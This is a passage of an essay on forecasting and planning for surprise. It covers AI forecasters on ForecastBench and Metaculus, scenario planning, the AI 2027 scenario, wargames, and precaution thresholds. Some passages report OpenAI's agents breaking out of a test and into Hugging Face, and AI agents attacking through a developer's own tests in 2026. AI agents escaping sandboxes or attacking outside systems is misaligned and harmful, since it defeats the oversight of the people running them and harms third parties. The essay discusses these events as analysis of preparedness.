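In 2024 the institute reported that interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters had produced 75 questions. By superforecasters' conditional estimates, the average question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites. This shows that experts can write better questions when interviewed methodically, but nobody can tell whether the conditional estimates are right until more of the questions resolve.

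### AI systems as forecasters

All of these procedures are slow. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Economist article, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through research. The one built by Cassi, a British start-up, resembles a Delphi panel with software in place of the experts. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

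The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters modestly ahead. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

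"Indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out a tie. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so if the forecasters were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. The human forecasts were also two years old. Superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone. The institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that this setup excluded the teamwork and updating that make superforecasters good. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it had a reason to object, but its own project's experiments support the point about teams.

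A more serious doubt is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows the forecaster a recent market price for each market question, and one older model's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of over 400,000 of the benchmark's forecasts, calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price unchanged.

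| Market questions on ForecastBench, August 2026 | Score (always answering 50% scores 50) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to demonstrably beating it. This makes Cassi's result more impressive, since it added information beyond the price, and nearly all the other results less impressive. Asking many AI systems is also a poor way to get independent opinions, because if they all start from the same price, their errors will correlate and averaging their forecasts will leave most of the error in place.

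AI systems have also won in open competition. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus' professional forecasters beat bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by a wider margin at the end than at the start. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending under 150 hours on it.

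de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks such contests are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered months and not years. He works with one of the AI forecasting companies, so his caution counts for something. A year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and he has changed his mind.

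In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and asks how far this extends. Officials usually need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a crash is if a certain party wins. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Alexander later reported in *Open Thread 461* that Cassi had replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them. That is the company's opinion of its own product, and the institute is preparing a proper test.

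A good conditional forecast can still mislead, because it doesn't separate causation from correlation. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if there is a recession and 50% if there isn't. Whoever wins, a recession has a 60% chance of lasting into the following year, and a new one has a 10% chance of starting. The chance of a recession that year is then 30% if the opposition wins and 17% if it loses, although the election result has no effect on the economy. AI systems could in principle make a forecast for all 1,024 combinations of ten such background factors, which no human panel would do. The institute is testing this approach in the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

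AI progress is the other exception on Alexander's list. He writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution holds up, that result carries 4.3 bits of surprisal. The AI forecasters may have learned caution from the human writing they were trained on, or they may rely on the same past trends as the human forecasters. In either case, their forecasts of AI don't yet provide an independent check on human ones.

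### Who thinks of the question?

Every accuracy figure above comes from questions that somebody had already written. Classical Delphi begins with a round for finding questions, in which the facilitator asks the experts which issues matter. Organisers usually skip this round to save time, and Rowe and Wright found that experiments had always skipped it too. There is therefore no evidence for or against this round, although it is the part of Delphi most relevant to surprise.

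The evidence for conditional trees is better, but it shows only that they produce more informative questions about a danger the organisers have already chosen. An interviewer in 2025 would have needed to talk to someone who ran a developer's cybersecurity tests, and to ask about accidents in those tests instead of extinction, to come up with the question of whether a test would reach a real company.

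AI forecasters could widen the search because they cost less to question. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the start-up Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems already write their own questions and then answer them. A government could get thousands of answers for the price of one superforecaster report, but it would have to decide which ones to act on. If 2,000 of the forecast events each had a 1% chance, about 20 of them should happen, and the government could not tell from the list which ones.

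Researchers could test question-writing much as they test forecasting. Several groups would each write a fixed number of questions about the coming year and seal them. Some groups would use an open Delphi round, some conditional trees and some AI systems. At the end of the year, judges who had not seen the questions would list the most important events, and the researchers would count how many of them each group had asked about.

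## Do scenarios and wargames prepare people for surprise?

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, which need not be likely. Planners use scenarios to explore consequences, whereas tournaments and expert panels start from a written question. Imagining an unfamiliar danger this way may prepare planners for it even if they can't predict when it will come, but they risk coming to believe that the scenario will happen.

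### From nuclear war to oil

The strategist Herman Kahn, whose technology forecasts for the year 2000 were mostly too optimistic, developed the scenario method at RAND in the 1950s. The word "scenario" came from film-making. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so Kahn had no record to extrapolate from. He wrote out step by step how such a war might begin and what might follow the first strikes, looking for moments when a government would still have a choice.

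The most famous scenarios come from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, most of the industry expected oil to stay cheap. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, and his colleagues studied what each exporting country wanted. They noticed that some exporters, above all Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, and so had reason to leave oil in the ground. In September 1972 they presented several scenarios to Shell's top managers, including one in which the price rose sharply by about 1975. Arab exporters cut production during the October 1973 war, and by January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled.

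Wack's team clearly saw the danger in advance. The evidence that this helped Shell is much weaker, because most of it comes from people who worked on the scenarios or later sold the method. Wack wrote that Shell cut its refinery plans sooner than its rivals did. Peter Schwartz, who succeeded him and then co-founded a scenario consultancy, wrote that Shell rose from one of the weaker of the seven big oil companies to one of the two largest. But Shell already ranked second by sales in 1970, behind the future Exxon. Shell also bought half of a nuclear reactor business around the time of the crisis and lost heavily on it. People without scenarios also saw the shock coming. James Akins, an oil expert at the US State Department, published a warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973.

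Shell is also a single case that people remember because it went well. Nobody has counted the companies that wrote scenarios and were surprised anyway.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

Planners have several ways of writing scenarios. A common one, which Schwartz helped to popularise, goes roughly like this:

1. List the forces that could affect the decision. For a government worried about AI misuse, these might include chip supply, electricity, regulation, the pace of research and who can get the best models.
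2. Choose the two that matter most and are hardest to predict.
3. Cross them to make four futures, and write a story explaining how each comes about.
4. Name early signs that would suggest the world is heading for one future and not the others.

| | A few companies control the best models | Anyone can download models nearly as good |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress slows** | Governments have time to write rules for a few firms | Misuse spreads, but defenders can catch up |
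| **Progress speeds up** | Power collects in a few companies, and outsiders know little | Dangerous skills spread faster than defences |

An early sign of the bottom right-hand future might be open models trailing the best closed ones by less than three months while time horizons double every three months.

The procedure makes planners take seriously at least three futures they don't expect. But they also choose the two forces for the axes, and they are likely to choose the ones that come to mind most easily. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could have happened in any of the four futures above, and a planner could write all four stories without thinking of it.

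### Why a good story is a bad forecast

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, since the detail might turn out false, but also easier to believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations in 1983.

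Every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension, so the two together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the analysts' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension. The same happened when Tversky and Kahneman asked about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The estimates were 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

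No individual analyst contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The mistake is also less common when people think in numbers of cases. In another of their studies, on heart attacks, 65% of people made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

Scenarios usually contain many more than two events. If a scenario has ten events and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding an eleventh event with the same chance lowers that to about 9%, though it may make the scenario more gripping.

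Writing several scenarios causes a related problem, because people give a possibility more weight once someone has divided it into parts. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. This probably happens because each part reminds people of cases they had overlooked.

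Philip Tetlock found the same effect in political experts. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments in which experts gave probabilities to possible futures for Canada, at a time when Quebec might have seceded, or for Japan. The outcomes covered every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts had worked through scenarios leading to the various outcomes, the probabilities added up to well over one. The flexible thinkers whom Tetlock calls foxes had been the better forecasters, but they showed the strongest effect because they were the most willing to entertain each story.

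Suppose an expert begins with these probabilities, invented for illustration, and then reads a detailed story about each outcome:

| | Before | After | After, scaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays as it is | 70% | 65% | 48% |
| Quebec gets much more autonomy | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Quebec secedes | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **135%** | **100%** |

Scaling the numbers removes the contradiction but not the bias. The expert's estimate of the chance of secession has still more than doubled, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

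Tetlock did find one benefit. Experts who imagined how past events could have turned out differently showed less hindsight bias.

### Are scenarios for prediction or preparation?

Defenders of scenarios reply that a fire drill is useful even if it makes people overestimate the risk of fire. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* applies this argument to AGI. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, highly consequential and not adequately prepared for. The report recommends treating AGI forecasts the same way, by asking how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

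It adds that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't help them choose. An official who is told that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. A scenario can include the policy and trace its effects, though the writer has to get those effects right.

Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the RAND report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its details are therefore worth checking, but its main recommendation is ordinary practice in defence planning.

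The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also gives a range of plausible outcomes by 2030, from progress slowing or levelling off, to continuing at its present rate, to accelerating dramatically. Almost nothing could prove this range wrong, so it is no use as a forecast, but it gives governments a reason to plan for more than one outcome.

But scenario planning can't ignore probability altogether. A ministry with money to prepare for only three of twenty contingencies must decide which are plausible enough, and the most vivid story tends to seem more plausible than it is.

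The National Academies committee that studied technology surprise in the US Army wrote that scenario planning "has been proven" to reduce overconfidence, confirmation bias and framing effects, and that studies show it improves decisions. The two sources it cites are weaker evidence than that suggests. One is a 1995 article by Paul Schoemaker that mainly explains the method. In his earlier experiments, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. That helps people whose ranges are too narrow, but wider ranges are not automatically better calibrated. The other is a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, in which the wording of a choice had less influence on management students who had done scenario planning. Neither source tested whether organisations that use scenarios are surprised less often.

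A 2015 study of professional transport planners supports the preparation argument more directly. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported that scenarios did not generally make the planners less confident in their judgements about long-term investments, but planners who considered several scenarios tended to favour more flexible investments. If that holds elsewhere, scenarios can improve plans even when they don't improve forecasts.

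### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, is unusual because its writers wanted it to be accurate. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the years to 2026. Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, compared that earlier scenario to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

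The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first finished an ending in which companies race ahead and humanity loses control, then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off from the same story. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the website of MIRI, an AI safety institute, praises the scenario but calls the hopeful ending a collection of "wildly optimistic miracles".

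Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers thought they meant that it would probably exist by 2027. Seven months after publication, the authors added a note explaining the difference. For example, if someone gives 5% to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 16% to 2028 and 13% to 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029.

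The AI 2027 scenario contains numbers and dates, so people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace by their estimate.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
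| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The average hides large differences between predictions. The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 points in the scenario, while revenue was slightly ahead of the predicted pace. The average also depends on the method. The figure of 58% to 66% is an average by category, used because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For METR's 80% time horizon, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports progress at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but 66% of the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

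The authors used the 65% to adjust their dates. The start of 2027 came 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 is 32 months, which moves the events of early 2027 to late that year. Likewise, the events of late 2027 move to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the story is right in outline and only its speed is wrong.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted would happen by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Events therefore took six months to cover five months of the scenario, a pace of 83%. This assessment was more generous than the authors' own, although authors may grade their own work generously.

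With more data, the authors raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd gives their later range as 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, since in September Anthropic was already earning more than the $55 billion a year it projected for the leading company later in 2026. It was also late in having a safety team first worry, in January 2027, that a model might be able to escape and hack other systems. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face six months before that date. The scenario was too early on politics, as it had China bringing its AI research under central control in mid-2026, and there is no public sign of that.

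### How the authors revised their dates

In January 2026 the authors expected that AI would not code fully autonomously until the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian. Ten months later they changed direction, writing in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI would probably be able to replace a company's best human researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

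Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone accounts for a speedup of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of AI 2027 on this one measure. In August, even under the most aggressive version of the team's model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The team members were among the people who had thought hardest about this possibility, and their surprisal was still more than 4.6 bits.

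The estimate rests on 11 weeks' work by four METR researchers at Anthropic, and the company's redactions make it hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, which is the mistake one would expect from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

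Critics have attacked the scenario from the start. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, told The Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that enormous inertia in the real world would delay social change. Some sceptics bet against it. Diego Basch, for example, will pay the AI Futures Project $100 if AI becomes a superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and will receive $100 if it doesn't.

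The most detailed criticism uses data from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that AI 2027 overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. AI 2027 had warned that real work might be harder than METR's tasks, but not that much harder. Naam also cites economists who found that increased spending could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

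A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings, or just over two years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October. His measure also has a weakness. Researchers choose which tasks to give a model, and if they give better models harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Both Naam and METR could be right if AI speeds up research by doing very many short tasks.

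AI 2027 has done well as a forecast so far, mostly on quantities that already had a trend. Its central claim, that automated research leads within months to AI far beyond human ability, has not been tested. There is little evidence that the scenario prepared anyone. US Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in an interview in May 2025, but that does not show that it changed what the government did.

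### What happens in a wargame

In a wargame or tabletop exercise, several people act out the scenario, each taking the part of a government, company or commander. The organisers describe a situation, the players decide what to do, and a referee rules on the results before the next turn begins. A wargame is a way to explore how people might respond once a situation has arisen. The National Academies committee points out that it is not strictly a forecasting tool, although many of the army officers who briefed the committee seemed to think it was.

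Role-playing may predict an opponent's decisions quite well. In 2002 Kesten Green compared three ways of forecasting what the parties to six past conflicts would decide. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. Experts in game theory were right 37% of the time. When groups of people, mostly students, took the roles of the parties and argued with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. In a later study with J. Scott Armstrong, people who only thought about each party's point of view were right 31% to 33% of the time, little better than chance. The benefit apparently comes from dealing with a live opponent, which also works against mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks as you do.

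Thomas Schelling, who helped design crisis games for American officials, argued that no one, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. Wargames can help because an opponent can think of some of them.

But Green's players chose from a short list of possible decisions, and no one has run a comparable test on new technology. Even when a game reveals a danger, people may not act on it. In a 1932 exercise, Admiral Harry Yarnell brought two American carriers close to Hawaii and launched a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning. The navy rehearsed a similar raid in 1938, but it did not mention Hawaii in its war warning three years later.

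Wargame referees can also protect a plan from unfavorable results. In May 1942, Japanese officers gamed their planned attack on Midway, and dice rolls sank two of their carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki overruled the result, sparing one carrier, and later let the other return to the game. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle a month later. Ugaki's decisions were partly defensible, because the game's losses came from land-based bombers, which hit nothing at Midway.

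### Games about AI

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The teams negotiate, choose what to research and react to crises that the organisers introduce. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games that they and other facilitators had run over four years. Teams often raced each other in ways that made everyone less safe. They also made international agreements and then struggled to keep them. Cybersecurity mattered more than many players expected, and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

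These are the facilitators' impressions, not measurements, and the designers chose the downsides of racing. A game that assumes AI will advance very fast can show how officials might behave in that case, but it can't provide evidence that AI will advance that fast. Likewise, the exercises behind AI 2027 could show how a president might react to superhuman AI, but they couldn't provide evidence about when it would arrive.

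Games are better at finding gaps in preparation than at predicting events. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 exercises pointed to weak monitoring at AI companies, which mattered in the next year's incidents. Players don't need to know when an emergency will happen to find that nobody has the authority to switch a system off.

Experts told the National Academies committee that traditional wargames work only for near-term technologies. Referees need to know roughly what a weapon can do before they can rule on its effects, and large games are too expensive and complex to repeat for every guess about the distant future. Such games may not work for AI capabilities even two years away.

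The committee, which looked only at the US Army, found no substantive evidence that the army's work on possible futures was connected to its scientists. One programme brings scientists into small wargames every quarter, and another develops the army's picture of war in 2040. The two programmes belong to separate commands and usually hold their meetings at different levels of secrecy. Ideas mostly pass from the commanders to the scientists, who often can't read the final reports. Neither programme admits people from universities or industry.

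The army does have one open programme, the Mad Scientist Initiative, which it set up after the 9/11 Commission blamed a lack of imagination for the failure to foresee the attacks. The initiative publishes its work and includes outsiders. But it has few staff and no way to turn its ideas into projects, and its organisers have found it hard to get their scenarios into the army's wargames.

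## How can institutions plan when forecasts may fail?

Betts argued that no reform can eliminate surprise. If he is right, institutions need plans that still work when their forecasts are wrong. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, urged the US Department of Defense to "prepare to be unprepared". He wanted planners to keep forecasting but to buy less of the equipment that would be useful only if a forecast came true.

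### Danzig's ten propositions

The first five propositions explain why planners keep relying on forecasts that fail. People predict because it works in daily life and because they find uncertainty unpleasant. When they get a good prediction, they ask for a harder one. An adviser who learns that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon will want to know when, how many and on what missiles. The Pentagon is especially attached to forecasts, partly because it spent the Cold War judging most purchases against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. But security decades ahead depends on technology, economics and politics all at once. In 1990 American planners did not expect the Soviet Union to break up, or their own forces to spend a decade in Afghanistan and Iraq. Danzig thinks that planning for several scenarios helps, but that the real event may not be among them.

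His other five propositions are recommendations:

1. Decide faster, but leave some choices, such as software, until as late as possible.
2. Build factories that can switch quickly to a new product.
3. Favour equipment that people can adapt to new uses.
4. Buy more equipment with a short working life.
5. Let different approaches compete, even if this means some duplication.

Faster decisions help because institutions don't have to forecast as far ahead. Fye and colleagues scored technology forecasts and found that shorter-range ones were right more often.

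Danzig's main example of slowness is the MRAP, a vehicle that protects soldiers from roadside bombs. These bombs caused 50% to 80% of American deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for MRAPs until late 2007. There were reasonable objections, since the vehicles tipped over more easily and military leaders hoped the wars would soon end. Danzig criticized the Pentagon for taking more than two years to settle these objections. He proposed a permanent fast track for needs that nobody had foreseen.

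He illustrated adaptability by contrasting the B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box" that has taken on jobs its designers never imagined, with the F-22 fighter, which suits a narrow mission. The comparison makes the B-52 look more adaptable than it is, because it can't survive against modern air defences unless more specialised aircraft deal with them first.

Vaccines are a better example. Danzig described a military research programme that could produce a million doses against an unknown virus within 16 weeks. The covid-19 pandemic later tested a similar idea. Moderna did not need to predict which virus would come, because it had developed a way to make vaccines that changes little more than a genetic sequence from one disease to the next. The first volunteer received a dose in March 2020, 63 days after the company settled on a sequence, though trials and approval took until December.

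Danzig also recommended watching the likely target instead of listing possible attacks. American detectors for biological weapons looked for particular germs in the air, and an attacker could defeat them by altering a germ. He proposed regular blood tests for police officers and firefighters, which could reveal an infection from any cause before symptoms appeared. An AI developer could apply the same idea by looking for any unexpected traffic leaving a test network, without guessing what a model might attack.

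Danzig accepted that governments can't diversify as investors do. An investor can own shares in a hundred companies and let some fail, but a country has only one army and keeps its tanks for decades. A country can still allow some variety in its equipment. For Iraq, the US Army wanted a 40,000-pound mine-resistant vehicle (MRAP), while the Marines wanted one closer to 16,000 pounds that their helicopters could lift. Commanders in Afghanistan later found lighter vehicles attractive because they needed to cross rough ground.

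### How Germany recovered from chaff

Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel, made a similar case about combat in *On Flexibility* (2011), arguing that armies depend too heavily on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield. The book's opening chapter, *Prediction and Intelligence*, points out that a weapon can surprise an army that already knows about it, as the Sagger missile did in 1973. Finkel therefore wanted forces that could recover quickly. Marcus (2014), in a review also titled *On Flexibility*, lists Finkel's grades of recovery. In the best case, an army recovers completely and finds a counter-response. Otherwise, it may neutralise the damage or at least reduce it.

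One of Finkel's successful cases began over Hamburg in July 1943. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* describes how Germany had divided the night sky along the bombers' routes into boxes about 20 miles wide. A long-range radar gave the first warning of a bomber. Short-range Würzburg radars then tracked it, and a controller on the ground guided a fighter towards it until the fighter's crew could see it or find it with their own radar.

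The British countermeasure, code-named Window and now called chaff, consisted of thin aluminium strips. A strip strongly reflects a radar's signal when it is half as long as the signal's wavelength. The Würzburg's wavelength was about 53 cm, so strips of about 27 cm filled its screen with false echoes. The fighters' radar had a wavelength of about 61 cm, which was close enough for the same strips to interfere with it.

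Window, strips of foil that aircraft dropped to confuse radar, was ready by early 1942, but the British government held it back for more than a year because it feared that Germany would copy it. German engineers had tested the same trick, and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had restricted work on it because he feared that the British would find out.

On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, each dropping a bundle of strips every minute. Searchlights swung aimlessly and controllers lost track of the bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts British losses over three raids at 2.4%, compared with 6% in earlier attacks on the city. That difference raised a crew's chance of surviving 30 raids from about 16% to about 48%. The raids killed more than 40,000 people, most of them in a firestorm on 28 July.

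The Germans recovered by relying less on the radars that Window had blinded:

- Single-seat day fighters flew over the target and looked for bombers in the light of searchlights and fires. The air force had begun testing this tactic shortly before Hamburg.
- Controllers stopped guiding one fighter at a time. As Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, recalled in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, they broadcast a running commentary on the bombers' position, height and direction to large numbers of fighters.
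- German listeners tracked the signals from the bombers' own navigation and jamming equipment.
- Engineers introduced a fighter radar with a wavelength of more than 3 metres, which the short strips hardly affected.

British losses reached record levels in early 1944. On a raid against Nuremberg that March, the RAF lost 95 of about 795 bombers, or 12%. According to O'Dell, Harris had to withdraw a third of his bombers from operations. Germany's recovery was complete by Finkel's standard, but it didn't last. From April, the RAF regained the advantage, helped by better jamming, the invasion of France and German fuel shortages. O'Dell thinks jamming mattered most, while most accounts stress fuel and the loss of radar stations to Allied armies.

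Germany recovered partly because it was flexible, but it also had time, spare fighters and a new tactic that it was already testing. France, which Finkel counts as a failure, collapsed within six weeks in 1940, so its defeat doesn't prove that its army was much less flexible. Recovery also came too late for the people who died in Hamburg, so an institution that faces a danger on that scale can't rely on adapting afterwards.

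### Which dangers deserve preparation?

*Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) divides surprises into "known" and "surprising" ones. Known surprises are the few for which the evidence is clear and the effects could be catastrophic, but the country has not prepared because doing so is difficult and expensive. The board, which advises the US defence secretary, gave attacks in space, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons as examples. Surprising surprises are the many that someone might have anticipated but that were buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities.

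For known surprises, the board wanted the defence secretary to check regularly that preparations were progressing, with exercises and "red teams" that play the enemy. For the others, it proposed one office to decide which possibilities to act on, which to watch and which to ignore for now, and a second office to get new equipment to troops quickly. The board thought officials could usually imagine the dangers but failed to choose among them.

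Window was a known surprise for Germany, whose engineers had tested the same device. The AI agents' attacks in 2026 are harder to classify. People knew about the general danger, but the route through a developer's own tests was hard to pick out from the many other possible routes. The classification can therefore depend on how broadly someone describes the event.

The board also conceded that the country "cannot afford to pursue them all". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that the possibility of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. Spending on remote dangers leaves less money for present ones, and strict rules can favour large AI companies over small ones. Rules can also prevent researchers from making discoveries, and nobody can count how many are lost this way.

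### When does a precaution pay?

An invented example shows why disagreements between forecasters matter even to cautious planners. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and entirely prevents a loss of 50. It pays on average if

50p > 1

where p is the chance of the loss without it, so p must exceed 2%, the same threshold as for the country deciding whether to mobilise against a possible attack. A forecaster who says 1% expects to lose 0.5 without the precaution and should reject it. One who says 5% expects to lose 2.5 and should accept it. Both consider the loss unlikely, but their disagreement decides the matter. If they had said 10% and 40%, they would have disagreed by much more and still made the same choice.

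False alarms raise the threshold. Suppose that whenever the institution takes the precaution and no loss was coming, it pays another 1 in disruption and lost trust. The precaution now pays only if

50p > 1 + (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed about 3.9%. The average of the two forecasts, 3%, was enough to justify the precaution before but no longer is.

False alarms can make people trust later warnings less. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Tornado warnings are frequent, however, and people may react differently to rare warnings about AI.

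### Reassessment triggers

Planners can avoid some false alarms by making small preparations and waiting for better evidence. A reassessment trigger is an observable event that requires them to reopen a decision. The RAND report gives two examples: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revisit any policy that assumes advanced AI is a long way off.

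To continue the invented example, suppose that a preparation costing 0.2 allows the institution to wait and take the full precaution only if a trigger occurs. The trigger comes in time before 80% of losses, and it also occurs in 5% of cases in which no loss was coming. If the chance of loss is 5%, the trigger occurs 8.75% of the time and misses a loss 1% of the time. The expected cost is then

0.2 + 0.0875 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.79

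The table compares the options, leaving out the extra cost of false alarms.

| Expected cost | 1% chance of loss | 5% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Take the precaution now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prepare and wait, if the trigger precedes 80% of losses | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Prepare and wait, if the trigger precedes 50% of losses | 0.50 | 1.52 |

With the better trigger, both forecasters should prepare and wait, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. With the worse trigger, they do need to settle it, because the more worried forecaster should take the precaution now and the other gains nothing by preparing.

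The right trigger for action depends on the policy. RAND recommends that demonstrated AI capabilities trigger security measures, even before a system is released, and that measured effects on jobs trigger help for workers. But a retraining programme takes time to set up, so a government has to do some of the work before the trigger occurs.

### Did a threshold give warning in 2026?

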